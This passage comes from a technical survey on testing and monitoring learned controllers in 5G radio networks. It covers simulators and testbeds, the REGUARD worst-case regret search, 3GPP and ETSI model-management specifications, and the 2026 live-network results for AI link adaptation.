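The system has not been built, so its speed, scalability and effect on service are unmeasured. The proposal also leaves open how to set priorities between two equally critical controllers, and how completely the four substitutes capture what a black-box model depends on. An assumption missing from the record cannot trigger a recheck, so an implicit conflict could pass through this layer undetected, as it does through the rule-based detector.

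## Testing before deployment and monitoring in service

Hidden dependencies, such as a coverage xApp's assumption that nothing else lowers the transmit power, often appear only when the controller runs. Engineers therefore run a new controller first in software, then on test hardware, and then in a few live cells. Each stage is closer to real service conditions but gives engineers less control. For example, they can replay the same deep fade a thousand times in a simulator but have to wait for one to occur in a live cell.

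### Simulators, emulators, twins and testbeds

| Environment | What it reproduces | What it usually misses |
|---|---|---|
| Simulator, such as the open-source ns-3 | Traffic, queues, scheduling and a formula for the radio channel | Whatever its programmers left out, often processing delays |
| Software-only network | Real base-station software, with programs in place of phones | Radio hardware, and more devices than one computer can run |
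| Emulator, such as Colosseum | Real base-station software and real radios, with a computer calculating the channel between them | Any obstacle or interference outside the calculated channel |
| Digital twin | One particular network, with live measurements to keep the copy current | Changes since the last update |
| Over-the-air testbed | Real phones, antennas and radio waves | Large numbers of users, and conditions that repeat exactly |

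Researchers use the term digital twin loosely, and some apply it to Colosseum too. A twin in the stricter sense, which is updated to match a real network, can go out of date quickly. If a crane goes up beside an antenna on Monday and the operator updates the twin on Friday, a controller that passes its test on Wednesday has passed under radio conditions that no longer match those in the real cell.

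The testbed in *REAL* is typical of academic testbeds in scale, with one cell and up to 12 devices: four cars, four users of video or home broadband, and four digital billboards. All 12 are programs on one desktop computer, and they exchange signal samples with the base-station software as messages instead of radio waves. The message system carries 28 Mbit/s in total and becomes unstable when more than three devices transmit at once, so groups of three take turns, and the controller never has to divide the cell among all 12 at the same time.

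The calculated channel also leaves out deep fades, because it represents reflections by a constant factor that lowers the power by about 1 dB. It does include the loss of signal with distance, noise and the frequency shift that movement causes. Each URLLC device receives 100 to 300 kB twice a second, with a delay target of 500 ms, whereas the ITU's reliability test uses 32-byte packets and a limit of 1 ms. The learned controller delivered more URLLC packets with low delay than a second learning method and four rule-based allocations. This is good evidence that the control loop works from end to end, but little evidence about whether it can meet URLLC targets.

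Tests with real phones are no larger. The over-the-air slicing experiments in earlier sections used one to ten devices, and X5G, a testbed that runs its radio processing on graphics processors, has been tested with up to eight phones at once. Neither kind of testbed comes near the ITU's density target of a million devices per square kilometre, so claims about mMTC at that scale are based on simulation.

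### Searching for the worst case

Even a long test on typical traffic may never include the combination of conditions in which a neural network does badly. In *Worst-Case Discovery and Runtime Protection for RL-Based Network Controllers*, Hè, Jin and Apostolaki (2026) built REGUARD, a tool that searches for such combinations. They tested three controllers, none of which manages a radio network. Pensieve picks the quality of the next piece of a video stream, Sage sets the sending rate of an internet connection (congestion control), and Park assigns jobs to servers (load balancing).

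REGUARD looks for conditions in which a controller does much worse than it could have done, a gap known as regret:

R(e) = J(best reference, e) − J(controller, e)

Here e is a scenario, a sequence of conditions such as the bandwidth in each interval, and J is the total reward in it. Suppose a slicing policy delivers 5 percent of URLLC packets on time when a truck blocks the antenna, and the best hand-written rule delivers 6 percent. In a traffic surge, the policy delivers 60 percent and the rule 98 percent. A search for the lowest score would return the blocked antenna, where no controller does well. The regret is 1 point there and 38 points in the surge, so a search for the highest regret would return the surge.

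The search runs as follows:

1. The operator sets limits on the scenarios, such as a maximum bandwidth or a packet loss of at most 0.01 percent, to keep them realistic.
2. A separate reinforcement learning agent builds a scenario step by step by choosing the conditions for the next interval.
3. REGUARD runs the controller and several established algorithms under the same scenario, each in its own isolated copy of the network.
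4. It takes the best of the established algorithms as the reference and calculates the regret.
5. The regret is the search agent's reward, so the agent learns to build scenarios that expose the controller.

| Controller | Gap on normal traffic | Gap in the scenarios found | Share of the gap removed by the first set of rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pensieve (video) | 1.09 on a log scale | 4.84 on a log scale | 85.0 percent |
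| Sage (congestion) | 1.7 percent | 63.8 percent | 80.0 percent |
| Park (load balancing) | 0.3 percent | 43.5 percent | 79.1 percent |

Hè and colleagues summarise the losses as 43 to 64 percent of achievable performance. The ends of that range are Park's and Sage's results. Pensieve's gap is on a logarithmic scale, so it does not convert directly into a percentage.

The scenarios also show why the controllers fail. On a fast link with occasional packet loss, Sage cuts its sending rate so sharply that its throughput is 94 percent lower than that of BBR, a widely used hand-written algorithm. Park is biased towards slow servers. In one scenario with many small jobs, it sent 97.3 percent of them to slow servers, while a simple rule sent 81.1 percent to idle fast servers.

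### Turning failures into rules

REGUARD then uses these failures to protect the controller. It compares the controller's decisions with those of the winning algorithm and labels each risky situation with a correction, either to back off or to push harder. It learns short rules from these labels, with thresholds on the current measurements. One of Park's rules flags a decision if the arriving job is small, slow server 1 has excess work and fast server 9 would stay lightly loaded. When no rule applies, the controller's action goes through unchanged. The result is a safety layer like those in the section on overriding actions, except that its rules come from a search for failures.

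The first set of rules removed 79 to 85 percent of the gaps. After three rounds of searching and relearning, Sage's gap had fallen to 3.8 percent and Park's to 2.4 percent. The rules also slightly reduced the gaps on normal traffic, whereas retraining the neural networks on difficult scenarios widened them, in the worst case making Sage's gap 15 times as large.

The mathematical guarantee is easy to misread. Let ε be the amount by which the search falls short of the best possible search, and δ the amount by which the reference falls short of the best possible controller in the worst scenario. Then

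regret found ≥ worst possible regret − ε − δ

Any regret that REGUARD finds is real, so the controller can do at least that badly. The inequality bounds how much worse it could do only if the engineer knows ε and δ, and calculating them exactly would require the worst scenario and the best controller, which the search cannot find directly. A gap of 3.8 percent after three rounds may therefore mean that few weaknesses remain, or that the search can no longer find them.

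### What would carry over to radio

Regret would transfer easily to radio because engineers already have reference algorithms, such as OLLA for link adaptation and proportional fair or fixed shares for slicing. A simulator or emulator can also replay the same fading for each algorithm, which is impossible in an over-the-air test because two controllers never encounter exactly the same fade.

REGUARD fixes the conditions of a scenario before it compares the algorithms, but some conditions in a cell depend on the controller. If a slicing policy makes a cell transmit more, neighbouring cells receive more interference and change their own settings, which in turn affects the first cell. The search would therefore also have to simulate the neighbours and their reactions.

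Sage's corrections are also too simple for a slicing controller. Sage adjusts a single rate, whereas a slicing policy that gives URLLC more resource blocks takes them from video or the meters. The rules would need a separate correction for each slice and a check that the total still fits within the cell's capacity.

Such rules add about 0.6 to 0.9 ms to each of Sage's decisions, which come every 10 ms. That delay would be acceptable in an xApp, but a scheduler with slots of one millisecond or less would need a faster implementation.

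Low regret does not guarantee that a policy meets a service agreement. In an overloaded cell where every algorithm misses its targets, regret is small even though customers get poor service. The search also does not estimate how often a scenario occurs. A surge that makes the policy fail might come every evening or once in ten years, and an operator can learn the frequency only from measurements in service.

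### Monitoring AI on the air interface

3GPP specifies some of these measurements in Release 19, its 2025 generation of 5G specifications. The release covers AI models for three tasks on the air interface, the radio link between device and base station. Huang, Wen and Li (2025), in *AI/ML Life Cycle Management for Interoperable AI Native RAN*, review how the network checks them:

| Task | What the model estimates | What the network measures |
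|---|---|---|
| Beam management | Which of many antenna directions will be strongest, after trying only a few | How often the predicted beams include one of the best measured ones |
| Channel prediction | The state of the radio channel 4 or 8 ms ahead | Similarity between the predicted and the measured channel |
| Positioning | The location of a device | The distribution of position errors |

Channel prediction is useful because devices typically report the channel only every 40 to 160 ms, so the reports are out of date for anyone who is moving. The similarity measure compares the antenna weights that suit the predicted channel, ŵ, with those that suit the measured one, w:

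similarity = |ŵᴴw|² / (‖ŵ‖² · ‖w‖²)

The score is 1 if the two sets of weights point the same way and 0 if they are perpendicular. For a device that has one receiving antenna and does not share its resource blocks, the score is the received signal power as a fraction of the maximum possible. A score of 0.9 means a loss of about 0.5 dB, and a score of 0.5 means a loss of 3 dB. A 3 dB loss may or may not cause a transport block to be lost, depending on how much margin link adaptation left, so a threshold on the score does not correspond to a fixed error rate.

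Responsibility for monitoring depends on where the model runs, as 3GPP's *38.300 v19.3.0* sets out. If the model runs in the network, the base station calculates its performance and does not tell the device what it decides. If the model runs in the device, the base station starts the monitoring and still makes the decision, based on either measurements or finished scores from the device. For channel prediction in the device, Huang and colleagues list three forms of report:

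| Mode | What the device sends | Use of uplink capacity |
|---|---|---|
| Type 1 | A one-bit warning after the similarity stays below a threshold for N checks in a row | Very low |
| Type 2 | Both the predicted and the measured channel | Highest, so mainly for debugging |
| Type 3 | The similarity score itself, for example in 8 bits | Low |

After a warning, the network can send the device a small update to the model, return to an earlier version, or switch the model off and go back to ordinary channel reports. These reports are a convenient fallback because every 5G device already supports them.

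The Type 1 warning can miss a bad model. If N is 5, a predictor that repeatedly fails four checks and passes the fifth never triggers the warning, although it fails 80 percent of its checks. The warning also takes time, because with a check every 40 ms, five failures in a row span at least 160 ms. A URLLC flow with one packet per millisecond sends about 160 packets in that time.

RAN4, the 3GPP working group that sets performance requirements for radio equipment, writes the tests that devices have to pass. In 2025 it was still developing tests for a Release 20 feature in which a model in the phone compresses the channel report and a model in the base station, perhaps from another vendor, restores it. According to Huang and colleagues, the tests will include performance benchmarks and a standard decoder, which lets a laboratory check a phone without relying on a particular vendor's base station.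 A device that passes meets the minimum performance requirements under test conditions, but its delay in a live cell also depends on the scheduler and the other users.

### Managing models across the network

A second specification, TS 28.105, covers the systems with which an operator manages its models. ETSI, the European standards body, publishes it as ETSI's *5G; Management and orchestration; Artificial Intelligence/ Machine Learning (AI/ML) management* (2025). It applies to learned functions for saving energy, balancing load and handing phones over between cells, among others, and follows each model through its life:

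1. **Testing.** The operator can request a test on separate data and choose the measures, such as accuracy or mean squared error. It can also have a group of models that work together tested jointly.
2. **Emulation.** The operator can run the model in an environment that imitates the live network. This step is optional, although the specification warns that performance in production "can be difficult to predict and guarantee".
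3. **Loading.** The operator can set conditions for putting a model into service, such as a minimum test score.
4. **Monitoring.** The management system compares the model's outputs with what actually happened, at intervals that the operator can set.
5. **Correction.** If a model hurts the network, the operator can retrain it, go back to an earlier version, or run the network without it.

ETSI's documents require ("shall") the management system to let an operator request tests and see how a model performs in service. They only recommend ("should") that it let the operator switch off a learned function or identify which model is causing a KPI to fall. An operator that relies on a fast switch-off should therefore make that feature a condition of purchase.

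The specification is more cautious about reinforcement learning. It recommends limiting the range of settings an agent may explore and calls for fallback actions, such as returning to a conventional algorithm or ending the learning process. It describes an online mode, in which the agent learns from a live network while controlling it, but the current version, Release 19, does not support that mode. It therefore does not manage controllers such as OnSlicing and xSlice, which keep learning while they run. One reason for caution is that an online agent may skip the separate testing and emulation steps.

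Both specifications give operators ways to measure, replace and switch off a model, but neither guarantees a service level, and the operator decides what performance is good enough. A model can pass every check on its prediction error while the URLLC queue grows for some other reason.

### Results from live networks in 2026

Most of the published field results are for one product, Ericsson's neural-network link adaptation. Ericsson published the T-Mobile figures below in a May announcement and the Optus figures in a March release (Ericsson, 2026). SoftBank (2026), a Japanese operator, and AT&T (2026) published their own figures. All four sets of figures compare the software with conventional link adaptation.

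| Operator | Setting | Gain in spectral efficiency | Gain in downlink throughput |
|---|---|---|---|
| T-Mobile | Large-scale trial on live traffic | Close to 10 percent | Up to 15 percent |
| SoftBank | Trial on its commercial network | About 10 percent on average, up to 25 | About 10 percent on average, up to 50 |
| Optus | One site | Not given | More than 20 percent per cell, in medium to poor radio conditions |
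| AT&T | Proof of concept, not live service | "Corresponding improvements" | Up to 20 percent |

SoftBank's best throughput gain is five times its average, so an "up to" figure can greatly overstate the typical gain. The companies involved also evaluated robustness and stability but published no figures for either. The Optus release promises better reliability but gives no figure. None of the four statements gives a block error rate or a rate of late or lost packets.

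Reports on other operators are less specific. *AI in the RAN moves toward the scale test* (Tomás, 2026) reports that Verizon and AT&T both see gains in throughput, spectral efficiency and coverage. Orange Spain tested the Ericsson software on its live network in Madrid in July (Telecompaper, *Ericsson and Orange Spain complete Europe's first live AI RAN trial*). In September, Orange was also preparing a live test of Nokia's competing platform. *Orange takes Nokia AI-RAN into live network testing* (Blackman, 2026) describes this as a commercial test of the efficiency gains that Nokia claims.

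Those claims need testing. IEEE Techblog reports that Nokia claims a current gain in spectral efficiency of more than 20 percent and expects 50 percent by 2027, but that a study Nokia commissioned calls 50 percent a best case that requires a heavily loaded cell with many well-separated users. Ericsson's chief technology officer cites 20 to 25 percent for the first models of its software, while the news site Light Reading gives roughly 10 percent for its link adaptation. The averages from T-Mobile and SoftBank are closer to 10 percent.

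The closest thing to a reliability figure is for a different function, a model that predicts whether a device is within coverage of another frequency. Its accuracy is 90 to 95 percent, according to TelecomLead's *Ericsson Launches AI in RAN Software to Boost 5G Performance*. This figure does not measure how many wrong predictions lead to dropped calls. Ericsson calls local retraining critical for this model because coverage varies from place to place. A test result from one site may therefore not hold for a model retrained at another.

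Rare failures hardly change average throughput or the average reward in training. If a new scheduler raised the share of late packets from 1 to 5 in 100,000, throughput figures would not show the change. Spectral efficiency can even rise because a controller takes more risks, as it did when Demirel and colleagues removed the penalty for failures from their policy.

Operators could publish tail figures, because live networks carry far more packets than any testbed. Even with correlated failures, a large trial would soon collect enough data to check a limit of 1 in 100,000. The figures are more likely missing because these trials are about mobile broadband. Ericsson's announcement with T-Mobile mentions streaming, gaming and video calls, and a late packet does little harm in most of these. An operator that plans to sell URLLC on top of a learned scheduler could switch groups of cells between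 the old and new schedulers on alternate days and count each user's late packets under both.
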